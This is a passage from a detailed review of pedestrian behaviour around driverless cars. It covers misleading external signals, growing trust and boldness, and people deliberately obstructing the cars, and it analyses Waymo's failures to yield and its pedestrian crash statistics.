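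- Text and symbols, such as "giving way" or the green walking figure from a traffic light. These are easier to understand, but only for people who are close enough to see them and can read the language.
- Flashing headlights, which many drivers already use to let somebody go first.
- Faces, with eyes that turn towards the pedestrian or a mouth that smiles.

Designers also have to choose whether a signal should tell pedestrians to cross or describe what the car is doing. Large and colleagues report a general preference for describing the car's actions, which leaves the decision to the pedestrian. The UK's Highway Code tells drivers not to wave or flash their lights to invite people across. But pedestrians may well take "I am giving way" as permission to go, so the distinction may matter less to them than to designers.

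The main arguments for signals are that they help pedestrians decide faster and feel more comfortable. In a virtual-reality study, Holländer, Colley and colleagues (2019) found that displays significantly reduced the time pedestrians took to decide. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, found that when a yielding car had its light on, people stepped out earlier, rated the encounter as less risky and trusted the car more.

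A signal saves time because braking is hard to see at first. The cars in that experiment approached at 48 km/h and were still travelling at about 40 after a second of braking. A pedestrian who sees a light come on can respond straight away, instead of taking a second or two to work out that the car is braking. This is also dangerous, because she would have used that time to check that the car was really slowing down.

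### When the light comes on and the car keeps going

Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested this danger directly. Their 60 participants, all students or university employees aged 18 to 35, each did 50 trials in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds. The simulator projects a street around participants, who can walk freely and see their own bodies. In each trial, a driverless car came round a blind corner towards a one-lane road, and the participant decided whether to cross.

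A white light band pulsed around the top of the car and on its grille. The researchers had made it brighter after people in pilot tests sometimes overlooked it. For half the participants (the early group), the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half (the late group), one second after. The researchers told all participants in the consent form that a lit car was yielding and that an unlit car might or might not yield.

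In the first 36 trials, the car always yielded when its light was on. This happened in 18 trials. With the light off, the car yielded in 6 trials and drove past in 12. In the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car continued at 48 km/h. It arrived about 2.8 seconds later, and crossing the lane at a normal walking pace takes 3 seconds.

Ten of the 28 people in the early group and 9 of the 25 in the late group were on the road when the car passed, about 36% overall. Most participants had walked to the edge of the road and paused. Those on the road when the car passed had set off as soon as the light came on, and some participants noticed in time and stepped back. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!*, Kaleefathullah (2020) reports that the car hit about 30% of participants.

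In the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove past with the light off, only 4 of 636 encounters ended with a participant on the road. This is the best evidence that the light was responsible, because it shows that the same people didn't otherwise assume a driverless car would stop for them.

This contrast is slightly overstated because the researchers excluded seven people who, between 7 and 17 times out of 18, walked out in front of cars that weren't yielding. They considered this behavior unrealistic, and it probably was, but a few of the seven may have been the kind of bold pedestrian that the over-trust argument is about. The results were generally the same with all 60 participants included.

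It was reasonable for the participants to expect a lit car to stop, because they had been told in writing that it was yielding and had seen this hold true 18 times in a row. But about a third of them mistakenly stopped checking that the car was slowing down, which Kaleefathullah and colleagues call misuse. The rest seem to have waited to see it slow down.

The collision rate probably exaggerates the danger, because the simulated car never braked. With hard braking and the half-second delay assumed earlier for driverless cars, a car at 48 km/h needs about 18 metres to stop. A real car that was 38 metres away when its light came on could therefore have stopped for someone who stepped out immediately, if it detected her. A misleading signal would usually cause a collision in these conditions only if the car also made a second mistake.

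The researchers had expected the early group to be more vulnerable, because they were used to seeing the light before any braking. The two groups did equally badly, but the comparison was imperfect because the failure trial changed the light's timing for both. In normal trials, the light came on when the car was roughly 46 or 56 metres away for the early group, and 21 or 31 metres away for the late group. In the failure trial it came on at 38 metres for everyone, which was later than the early group was used to and earlier than the late group was used to.

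### When the car is slowing for something else

A signal can mislead people without any malfunction. A car may brake for a queue, a red light or another pedestrian further along, and someone at the kerb may assume it is stopping for her.

Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, put 30 people in this position in virtual reality. Two cars were waiting at a red light 34 metres to the participant's left, and two more approached from the right at 48 km/h, 3 seconds apart. The first of the approaching cars always drove past to join the queue. As it passed, the second began to brake, and participants could cross in front of it if they felt comfortable.

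In 24 of every 30 trials, the second car stopped 3 metres short of the participant. In the other 6, it was braking for the red light and drove through the crossing point at a calculated speed of about 27 km/h. The two kinds of braking looked similar at first, with speeds differing by only about 3 km/h after one second.

Each participant did 30 trials with no signal, 30 with a slowly pulsing cyan light band and 30 with flashing headlights. The signal started whenever the car began to brake, whatever the reason, and the researchers didn't explain what it meant.

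Many participants crossed as soon as the first car had passed, when the second was still about 40 metres away, and others waited until it had almost stopped. The interesting crossings are the ones in between, when the car was 6 to 39 metres away and its intention was still unclear. Here is how often they happened:

| Signal | Car yielding to the participant | Car slowing for the red light |
|---|---|---|
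| None | 21% | 11% |
| Pulsing light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

Participants could tell the two situations apart to some extent, since they were at least twice as likely to cross in this range when the car was yielding. Flashing headlights made them more willing to cross in both situations. The light band made no significant difference.

The car hit participants 14 times, 11 of them when it flashed its headlights. That is about 6% of the trials in which the car flashed its headlights while slowing for the red light, compared with under 1% of the equivalent trials with the light band or no signal. All 14 collisions involved the same 5 people, and Lee and colleagues had already excluded a sixth, whom the car hit in 17 of 18 such trials. As with jaywalking, a small minority may account for most of the risk.

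Flashing headlights probably had more influence because people in Britain commonly take them to mean "you go first". They are also visible from further away than the light band, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation. Understanding still seems to matter, because the Leeds light band, which had a strong effect, came with an explanation and this one did not. People are unlikely to over-trust a signal they don't understand, but such a signal doesn't help them either. The better they understand a signal, the more likely they are to act on it when it is wrong.

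These results may not be specific to driverless cars. Lee and colleagues didn't test a human-driven car, and a human driver who flashed the headlights while slowing for a queue might well have misled people just as often.

### Does a signal help people notice a mistake?

A signal could also help pedestrians calibrate their trust better by showing them which cars are going to yield. *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Faas, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) examined whether displaying the car's intention has this effect. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* provides some evidence that it can, from an experiment comparing a signal for the car's current state with one for its intention. With both signals, when a car failed to yield and its signal stayed off, the missing signal drew people's attention to the failure. However, people repeatedly misread the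 state signal as a sign that the car was going to yield.

The danger therefore depends heavily on how a signal fails. If the light comes on only once the car has detected a pedestrian and decided to stop for her, a car that hasn't detected her stays dark, which is a cue to wait. The light is dangerous when it comes on for another reason, such as a fault or a different pedestrian. A light band that everyone on the street can see doesn't show whom the car is yielding to.

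### How trust falls and recovers

After each trial, Kaleefathullah and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in the car from 1 to 10. In the two trials in which the light misled them, the second of which was the last trial, average trust fell to around 2 and perceived risk rose to about 8. Trust recovered as soon as the light was accurate again, but not completely. In the 12 trials after the first failure, the early group trusted the lit car significantly less than in the 12 before it. The late group's trust also fell, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

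The sharp drop and rebound may partly reflect the wording of the question. Participants rated the car's behaviour and appearance, probably with the encounter they had just had in mind. They could therefore have given a low score after a car nearly ran them over and a higher one after it stopped for them, without changing what they expected the next car to do.

After the first failure, both groups waited longer before stepping out. When the light misled them again in the 50th trial, only 5 of the 53 participants were on the road, compared with 19 the first time. Most of the others seem to have learned from one bad experience to check the car's movement.

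All five were in the late group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early group had learned to use the extra time to check, while the late group had no extra time. This explanation is plausible, but the difference is based on five people, and the researchers say the result needs replication.

Participants in Lee and colleagues' experiment also learned from experience. Of the 11 collisions that happened when the car flashed its headlights, 9 were in the first two trials of the block in which the car was slowing for the red light. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, people soon went back to crossing as they had before a car failed to yield, even though the trust they reported took longer to recover. Learning from experience is dangerous on a real street, where the first failure might injure someone.

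Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, regard a quick recovery of trust after an error as a possible sign of over-trust. Each of their 18 participants did 12 trials in virtual reality with a car that displayed a green walking figure when it was going to stop and a yellow hand when it wasn't. The display was wrong in the ninth trial for half of the participants. Their trust fell sharply, then recovered in the tenth. Afterwards, 7 of these 9 people still said the car had behaved as expected.

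Their behavior looks much less like over-trust. Nobody crossed in any of the faulty trials, but only four or five people saw the dangerous version, in which the car displayed the green figure and kept going. If each of them had a 36% chance of stepping out, as in the Leeds simulator, there would still be an 11% to 17% chance that none of them would, so the two experiments don't really conflict.

Holländer and colleagues' participants may also have been waiting for the car to stop before they crossed. On average, they stepped out about 13 seconds after a trial began, while a car that didn't slow down would have reached them less than 5 seconds after it appeared. The remaining participants saw a yellow hand on a car that was stopping, and they all stayed put even after it had stopped. They too put the display ahead of the car's movement, but this only delayed them.

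### Displays on a real street

In these simulators, participants had little to look at except one or two cars, and most knew what the signal meant. Large and colleagues tested displays on pedestrians who weren't expecting them. A driver hidden in a seat costume drove a Nissan Leaf around the University of Nottingham campus, past three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point, while a researcher in the back seat operated the display. The team analysed video of 520 pedestrians and collected 64 survey responses.

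The car had one of three displays, or none. The first was a face whose eyes scanned the road, then smiled and showed the words "I am giving way" in a speech bubble. The second was a picture of a car with the words "giving way". The third was a strip of lights above the windscreen that imitated a single eye, which moved from side to side and blinked when the car yielded. The blinks spelled "I, AV" in Morse code, according to *I, AV*, a short earlier report on the same study (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023). Of the 18 survey respondents who had mainly seen the light strip, 15 found it unclear.

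Almost everybody crossed in front of the car, with or without a display. Of the 43 respondents who were waiting to cross, 37 said they trusted the car to stop, but only 17 had noticed the display before deciding, and 10 said it had influenced them. When asked what mattered most, about 80% of respondents named the car's speed, distance or position, and 16% named the display.

People looked at the car for longer when it had a face (2.9 seconds on average) than when it had no display (1.9 seconds), and they took longer to cross (8.5 seconds compared with 7.6). Over-trust would be expected to have the opposite effect, and the slower crossings also undermine the claim that signals get people across faster. Large and colleagues attributed the differences to curiosity. Crowding could also explain them, because 276 of the 520 pedestrians met the car while it had the face, compared with 99 when it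 had no display, in about the same filming time.

Looking at the display isn't necessarily safer either, because someone reading a speech bubble or taking a photograph, as some pedestrians did, is not watching the other lane.

The Nottingham study can't show whether displays cause over-trust on real streets, because the car gave way to everyone. Relying completely on the display was therefore never a mistake, and people who did so would have looked the same on video as people who had checked the car's speed first. In addition, most of the crossings were zebra crossings, where people expect any car to stop. The study does show that a new display has little influence on people who haven't noticed it or learned what it means. That would probably change if the same signal appeared on thousands of cars.

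### Do people stop reading the car's movement?

Critics worry that pedestrians who get used to signals will stop paying attention to how cars move. The Leeds results only partly support this, because most of the people who ignored the car's movement at first seem to have checked it more carefully after the light misled them. Eisele (2025) likewise concludes, from five experiments in the thesis *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, that speed and distance remain crucial even when signals influence the decision to cross.

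Eisele also found that experience with signals can change how people behave around human-driven cars, and that the size of this change depends on how common the signals are. A pedestrian who has learned to wait for a light might hesitate when a human driver brakes for her, or might rely too much on a driver's flashing headlights. Experiments that test only cars with signals would miss both effects.

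## Do people grow bolder as they learn that the cars stop?

People probably come to trust driverless cars more as they see the cars stop, but researchers have hardly tested whether people then cross more boldly. There is better evidence that people take advantage of a car when they know it will yield, though most of that evidence comes from a virtual-reality game that rewarded them for doing so.

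### What repeated experience can teach

Suppose a woman has no idea how often driverless cars yield, so she considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. If the cars then yield to her *n* times in a row, a result known as Laplace's rule of succession gives her best estimate for the next encounter:

chance that the next car fails to yield = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

After 20 encounters the estimate is about 4.5%, and after 200 it is about 0.5%. Someone who meets two robotaxis a day reaches 200 in just over three months. It makes sense for her to rely on the cars more and more, as long as the next encounter resembles the earlier ones.

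But if she has always waited at the kerb until the car slowed down, she has learned little from her 200 encounters about what would happen if she stepped out when a car was 2 seconds away. She might also work up to that gradually, stepping out slightly sooner each week because it seemed safe the week before. The first time a car couldn't stop soon enough, it could hit her.

Hulse thinks that in the long term pedestrians might try bolder behaviour as they gain experience or see how other people fare, and keep whatever gets them across sooner.

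### Twenty minutes with a robotaxi

Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, studied how pedestrians learn from encounters with robotaxis on a public road in China. They recruited 33 people who lived near a zebra crossing without traffic lights, in an area where robotaxis operate commercially. All but two were under 35. A car from the robotaxi company Pony AI drove over the crossing repeatedly, among ordinary traffic and other robotaxis. For 20 minutes, participants crossed as many times as they could, deciding each time when it was safe.

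Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after. Trust rose significantly, as it did over repeated trials in some simulators, but Chang and colleagues don't state how much it rose on average. They report that the cars consistently slowed down or stopped for people, so participants were probably right to trust these cars more at this crossing.

Trust rose most among people who said they would feel safe crossing in front of driverless cars and interacting with them. Each extra point on this seven-point scale was associated with 0.69 points more trust before the experiment and 0.82 points more after it. Participants filled in the scale at the end, so this doesn't show that it can predict whose trust will change. Anyone who came to trust the cars during the 20 minutes would have scored higher on both the scale and the second trust questionnaire. The published statistics are also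 inconsistent. The table lists the interaction as −0.31 with a standard error of 0.34, which would not be significant, but lists the *p*-value as 0.01.

More worryingly, people who make mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without checking the traffic, trusted the cars more than other participants did. Chang and colleagues suggest that the cars reinforced this trust by responding safely when these people stepped out carelessly. If so, the least careful pedestrians would get the most encouragement to rely on the cars. But if this explanation is right, their trust should also have risen faster during the experiment. According to the abstract, it did, but the final model shows only that their trust was higher overall, which could have been true before they encountered the car.

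A safety driver also sat in the front seat. He never intervened, and the researchers had told participants that the car was fully unmanned, but anyone who saw him could have counted on him to brake in an emergency. So it is impossible to tell how much of the extra trust was in the car alone. The study also had no comparison with human-driven cars, so some of the rise may reflect growing comfort with a busy crossing.

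A drone filmed every crossing, but the paper reports only the questionnaires. Comparing the time gaps that each person accepted in the first and last few minutes would test much more directly whether people grow bolder.

### Slow shuttles in Greenwich

Hulse observed behaviour directly in the GATEway project, which ran four driverless shuttle pods through a shared space in Greenwich, London, in 2018. Each pod was labelled "driverless" and travelled at about 15 km/h. A steward on board could take over, but people outside couldn't see in through the reflective windows.

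At an unmarked crossing point, 59 of 66 pedestrians (89%) didn't wait for the approaching pod to pass, compared with 60% to 65% in studies of human-driven vehicles that Hulse cites. The difference doesn't necessarily show that people are bolder around driverless vehicles. The human-driven vehicles were mostly ordinary cars on ordinary roads, and people may be just as willing to walk out near a human-driven vehicle moving at 15 km/h.

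Hulse also reports that 74% of those who didn't wait accepted an unsafe gap, defined as 10 metres or less. But many of them walked behind the pod, where a short gap matters much less. Only 17 of the 66 crossed in front of a pod that was within 10 metres, and even some of those crossings were borderline. A pod 10 metres away arrives in 2.4 seconds, and the project's own report, *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles* (Hulse, Xie and Galea, 2018), states that a younger adult needs 2.1 to 2.5 seconds to cross the lane.

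Hulse describes the pedestrians' initial boldness as diminishing, but this refers to changes during a single crossing, not over weeks of experience. For example, 19% of those who crossed in front sped up on the way, and 30% of those who crossed behind slowed down.

People gave way more often when they met a pod while walking, jogging or cycling along the shared lane. When a pod approached head-on, 95% of them moved aside, compared with 73% when it approached from behind. When no pods were around, more than half kept to the middle of the lane or spread out across it. People in groups were less likely to give way than people on their own.

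Hulse suggests that people may have moved aside because they weren't used to the pods and fell back on their habit of letting motor vehicles pass. If so, they might give way less often once the pods became familiar. The study can't test this because the observers didn't record how often anyone had met a pod before, though most of the people were probably local residents or regular commuters. The observers worked at the site for five weeks, so comparing the first week with the last might have given a rough answer, but Hulse doesn't report that comparison.

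The project's surveys don't show that experience has a large effect on attitudes. Before the trial, 43% of respondents were positive about driverless vehicles, compared with 84% during it, but the two surveys questioned different people. Of the 65 respondents in the second, 57 were passengers and only seven answered as pedestrians. People who choose to ride in a driverless pod are likely to have a good opinion of it already.

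### Watching a supervised car

*Cyclist and pedestrian trust in automated vehicles* (Parkin, Crawford and colleagues, 2022) reports trials that recruited 134 people at the University of the West of England in Bristol. Participants who mainly walked or cycled stood on the pavement of closed campus roads while an automated Land Rover repeatedly drove around a circuit and had to stop for a researcher acting as a pedestrian. The participants were not allowed to cross in front of the car themselves. It operated at level 3 and had a safety driver, so it wasn't driverless in the sense used here. All participants also rode in a simulated version of the car.

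After each manoeuvre, participants rated their trust from 0 to 10. Average ratings ranged from 7.3 to 8.4 and didn't differ significantly between people who mainly walked and drivers, who sat inside the real car.

Watching the car yield didn't always increase trust. At the zebra crossing on the real road, the average trust rating was 8.4 when the crossing was empty but 8.1 when the car stopped for the pedestrian. Parkin and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that seeing somebody on the crossing may have reminded participants of the danger. Trust was higher when the car waited for an oncoming cyclist before overtaking a parked car (8.2) than when the road was clear (7.7).

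Participants saw the real circuit up to three times and the simulated one twice. Parkin and colleagues report a change between laps only for the first event in the simulator, where trust rose significantly on the second lap, probably because the car's sudden, noisy start had surprised people on the first. The study therefore offers little evidence that familiarity builds trust, and none about whether it makes people bolder, since participants had nothing to decide.

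### Knowing that the car will stop

A pedestrian may step out because she knows the car will stop. She is using the car's caution to go first, which delays its passengers but doesn't put her in much danger. She should be distinguished from pedestrians who over-trust the car, because accurate information should make them more careful, whereas she already has it.

*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) used a virtual reality game to test whether people take advantage of cars that yield. The 36 participants delivered pizzas across a busy street. Cars came past in two waves at 50 km/h, and the gap of about 3 seconds between the waves was too short to cross in unless the next car yielded. That car was either driverless or human-driven. The researchers told participants that driverless cars would always yield, and they did. Human drivers stopped only if the participant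 signalled to them, and then only half the time.

Participants earned one point for each delivery, or two if they beat a timer. In urgent trials, they could beat it only by jaywalking. They believed that their pay, between 8 and 10 euros, depended on their score and that a fatal collision would end the game.

The estimated probability of crossing was 73% in front of a driverless car and 26% in front of a human-driven one. These figures exaggerate the difference because the 26% covers only people who set off without waiting for the driver to respond. When crossings after a successful signal are included, participants crossed in 71% of trials with driverless cars and 57% with human-driven ones.

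When Şahin and colleagues compared driverless cars only with human drivers who were willing to stop, the difference disappeared (71% and 72%). The comparison is slightly uneven because it leaves out people who stepped out in front of human drivers without waiting for a response but keeps those who did so in front of driverless cars. Still, it suggests that participants cared about whether the car would stop, not whether a computer was driving.

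Şahin and colleagues say the results point towards over-trust, and one participant recalled crossing before the driverless car had shown its blue braking light. But the cars never failed to yield and the participants had accurate information about them, so their trust was well calibrated. The experiment shows what people might do if they became certain that driverless cars always stop, but not that experience would make them certain.

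The game also tested whether other people's presence would restrain participants. Here are the estimated probabilities of crossing for both kinds of car combined:

| Who else was there | All trials | Only cars that would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 38% | 81% |
| A mother and child, waiting | 39% | 73% |
| A police officer | 16% | 36% |
| Someone who walked out and stopped the traffic | 74% | 100% |

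The police officer had a strong effect, but the scoring could explain it. The officer caught jaywalkers half the time, and anyone caught got no points. In an urgent trial, jaywalking in front of a car that was sure to stop was worth an average of one point (half of two), the same as waiting. In a non-urgent trial, waiting was worth two points, more than jaywalking was worth on average. Participants didn't know the exact odds, but they had reason to be careful. Following the person who walked out was hardly a violation, because that person had removed the danger by stopping the cars.

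The mother and child made no significant difference overall, although most participants said that children would restrain them on a real street. An animated parent's disapproval may have less influence than a real parent's.

Participants in this game didn't have to discover that the cars would stop. Şahin and colleagues describe a larger virtual-reality study, with 180 people, in which some teenagers worked it out for themselves. Once they realised that the cars were reacting to them, they stepped back and forth in the road to play with the cars. In another experiment, after several driverless cars had passed without yielding, participants crossed to save time, relying on what they knew about the cars' emergency brakes.

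### Testing the person with the brake

Soni and Fox ran one of the few such studies to use a real driverless vehicle. Each of their 27 participants crossed its path 20 times. For safety, it moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps to match its speed. The vehicle was programmed to compete for priority, so it didn't always slow down. An operator on board had to hold down a switch to keep it moving and could stop it immediately by letting go.

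The operator made three emergency stops in 540 crossings. The participants involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one, so they were relying on a person rather than the vehicle's software. Participants in the Chinese robotaxi experiment could have relied on the safety driver in the same way, so results from supervised cars may not apply to cars with nobody inside.

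Soni and Fox also estimated how much participants wanted to avoid a collision. In the model that best fitted participants' choices, a collision was as bad as waiting 3 seconds, whereas the researchers would expect a figure of millions of seconds in real traffic. A vehicle this slow was very unlikely to hurt anyone, so the low figure is weak evidence about behaviour on ordinary streets. Soni and Fox don't report whether participants became more assertive between the first crossing and the twentieth.

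### Are people readier to bully a driverless car?

The research on "bullying" driverless cars is mostly about other drivers. *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022) describes a 2020 survey of 495 drivers in China and 503 in South Korea. Respondents read descriptions of 11 situations, such as being stuck behind a slow car, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to do something aggressive, such as overtaking on the wrong side. The other car was automated for some respondents and human-driven for others. Respondents were more willing to act aggressively towards the automated car.

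Dislike of automated cars doesn't explain much of people's intention to bully them. The correlation between attitudes to the cars and this intention was only −0.087, so attitudes accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

In a follow-up with 956 people, Liu and others looked for a moral explanation. Participants watched a video of a car braking hard in front of another, and were told that the car behind was either automated or human-driven. They judged the behaviour less negatively when the car behind was automated, but only when the questions reminded them which kind of car it was. People may therefore feel freer to obstruct a driverless car because they think it is less wrong, as well as because they expect the car to yield.

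The evidence is mixed. In another of Liu's studies, drivers were about as willing to be polite to automated cars as to human-driven ones. But Liu also cites a field experiment by Soni, Reddy and colleagues (a different Soni), in which drivers accepted significantly shorter gaps in front of a car they took to be automated. Hulse adds that in that experiment, positive information about driverless vehicles appeared to increase both drivers' trust and their risky behaviour. The experiment is more relevant to the over-trust argument than a questionnaire about intentions, but pedestrians have much more to lose than drivers if they are wrong about a car.

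### Blocking cars on the street

Some people obstruct cars they think are driverless. In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) describe ten incidents from five hidden-driver studies in three countries over four years. They call the behaviour "griefing", a term from online gaming for deliberately harassing other players. It ranged from playful to aggressive and, according to Şahin and colleagues' summary, included purposely stepping in front of the car.

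Hulse saw a similar case in Greenwich. A young man noticed a pod coming up behind him and deliberately stayed in front of it, so it had to follow him slowly. He eventually swore or shouted at it, made an aggressive gesture and let it through. Another man forced a pod to stop by pressing his face against its window, apparently out of delighted curiosity.

These cases show that deliberate blocking happens, but not how often it does. The ten incidents come without a count of all the pedestrians who met the cars, and people who make a scene are more likely to get noticed than people who quietly step out early. In Greenwich, there was one clear case of deliberate blocking in 264 passing encounters, or about 0.4%, though with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as about 2%. The figure also applies only to slow pods that most people were meeting for the first few times.

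Harassment does not always involve trust. Liu's examples from the press include a 2018 Arizona report of a slashed tyre and a gun pointed at Waymo's vans, and neither act depends on expecting the van to yield. People can also have several motives for stepping in front of a car. Moore and colleagues say it is unclear how long griefing will take to subside. People who step out from curiosity may lose interest once the cars are familiar, but those who do it to save time will have just as much reason to continue.

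## Do today's driverless cars always yield, and do crash records show over-trust?

Today's driverless cars don't always yield. Waymo's cars sometimes drive past people who have stepped onto a marked crossing, partly because the cars estimate whether a person means to cross. Even so, they seem to injure pedestrians much less often per mile than human drivers do. Crash records can't show whether pedestrians trust the cars too much, because crash reports don't have to include what the pedestrian expected, and no report is filed when someone crosses safely.

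### One step off the kerb

In late 2024, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed himself trying to use a marked crossing in San Francisco. In one week, he recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that didn't stop for him (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* reports that the road had a 35 mph speed limit and that cars passed him even when he was stuck on a small median halfway across.

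The jmason.ie blog post *Waymos don't stop for pedestrians* (2025) puts the rate of failing to stop at 70%. If that figure and the "more than a dozen" failures come from the same count, Fowler met about 19 cars (13 ÷ 0.7), and the true failure rate at his crossing could be between about 45% and 85%. A pedestrian who expected every Waymo to stop there would often have been wrong.

The way Fowler crossed probably affected the result. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* describes a video in which he takes one step from the kerb, then stops to see what the car will do. Many human drivers would take that as an invitation to go first. Waymo responded that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", such as whether the person is moving forward, and that a car might not stop if the cars beside it aren't yielding. It also cited "social norms". Fowler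 countered that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crossing.

The exception for neighbouring cars may protect pedestrians, since a robotaxi that stops alone on a wide road can draw someone into the path of traffic in the next lane. Relying on a pedestrian's forward motion is more of a problem, because a car that stops for people who keep walking and drives past people who hesitate rewards boldness. Zou and colleagues programmed some of their virtual cars this way. A pedestrian who worked out the rule would understand the car correctly, but would also learn to step out before it showed any sign of slowing.

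Millard-Ball's argument also looks weaker if cars behave like this, because a car that sometimes drives on gives pedestrians a reason to wait.

Fowler's test covers one man at one crossing, and Waymo has changed its software since. Finding out whether Waymo's cars yield less often than human drivers would require repeating the test with both at the same crossings. It would also help to vary how pedestrians approach, because a car that passes someone who has stopped might have braked for someone who kept walking. Fowler tested only whether the cars let a pedestrian go first, which is a different ability from avoiding hitting one.

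### Close calls

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a 2026 CNN investigation that covered a much wider range of complaints. CNN drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. These sources described hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians, entered construction zones, got in the way of emergency crews or drove into floods. San Francisco residents reported close calls with pedestrians, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users.

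Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is true, but the fraction doesn't measure how often the cars fail to yield. Most people don't file a complaint when a car drives past them. Fowler alone found more than a dozen cases in a week at one crossing, so the hundreds that CNN found are probably a small part of the total. The number of rides is also a poor measure of encounters with pedestrians, since one ride can involve many or none.

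Individual close calls are also hard to interpret. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a dispute over a two-year-old girl who fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father on 28 August 2026. He said that a Waymo waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to get between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believes she could easily have been killed. Waymo disputes this, saying that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car was already stationary when he moved the stroller into its path.

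The 4-metre distance fits both accounts. A car that had detected the girl might well stop that far away (the most cautious cars in Jayaraman and colleagues' virtual street stopped 3 metres away), but so might one reacting to the stroller. The car's recordings could show which happened first.

The father's reaction is more informative about trust. He told the San Francisco Chronicle that the car was displaying a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he didn't wait to see whether it would stop. About a third of participants in the Leeds simulator stepped out because of a light alone, but this father didn't rely on the car's signal. If Waymo's account is right, he trusted the car less than was warranted, though it made sense not to wait with a child on the ground.

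### How often do the cars injure pedestrians?

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had been in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas. The count for Waymo's cars includes crashes that weren't the car's fault.

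The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Three researchers read the crash descriptions that companies had sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. In about 50 million driverless miles, they found one such Waymo crash involving a pedestrian.

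Here are the figures side by side. Waymo doesn't print confidence intervals for pedestrians, so the first two are calculated from the crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact:

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Pedestrian crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer | 84% to 97% fewer |
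| Waymo, to March 2026 | 220.6 million | 6 | 81 | 93% fewer | 84% to 97% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | 1 | About 4 | 76% fewer | 97% fewer to 69% more |

The IIHS result for pedestrians is not statistically significant, and on its own it does not rule out that Waymo's cars hit pedestrians more often than human drivers do. The study's better-known finding, that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall, is based on 64 crashes and is much more certain.

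The two comparisons also use different benchmarks. Waymo's works out to 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, about four times the IIHS study's rate of 0.084 police-reported pedestrian crashes. This is partly because Waymo adjusts for injury crashes that aren't reported to the police, about a third of the total, which raises its benchmark by nearly half. Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which presumably have more pedestrians than the whole urban areas IIHS used.

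At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 7, which is 69% fewer, with an interval from 37% to 88%. This comparison probably understates the reduction if Waymo's cars spend more time on crowded streets. The reduction is very likely real, but its size depends a lot on the benchmark.

Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed research by its own staff, most recently a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study compared 11 types of crash and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. At Waymo's current rate, its cars would have only one or two pedestrian injury crashes in 56.7 million miles. Waymo's newer figures cover nearly five times as many miles, so they are a better guide to pedestrian safety, although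 they appear on the company's website, not in a journal.

These findings apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had two driverless crashes with pedestrians that were potentially worth reporting to the police, but without its mileage, outsiders can't tell whether two is high for the distance its cars drove.

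### What happened when pedestrians were hit

The crash closest to the over-trust scenario happened near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes it from video. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. An empty Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph, in a 25 mph school zone, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

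According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo said the car had detected the girl and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. With the hardest braking assumed earlier, the car would have stopped within another half a metre. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. Federal records showed this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child.

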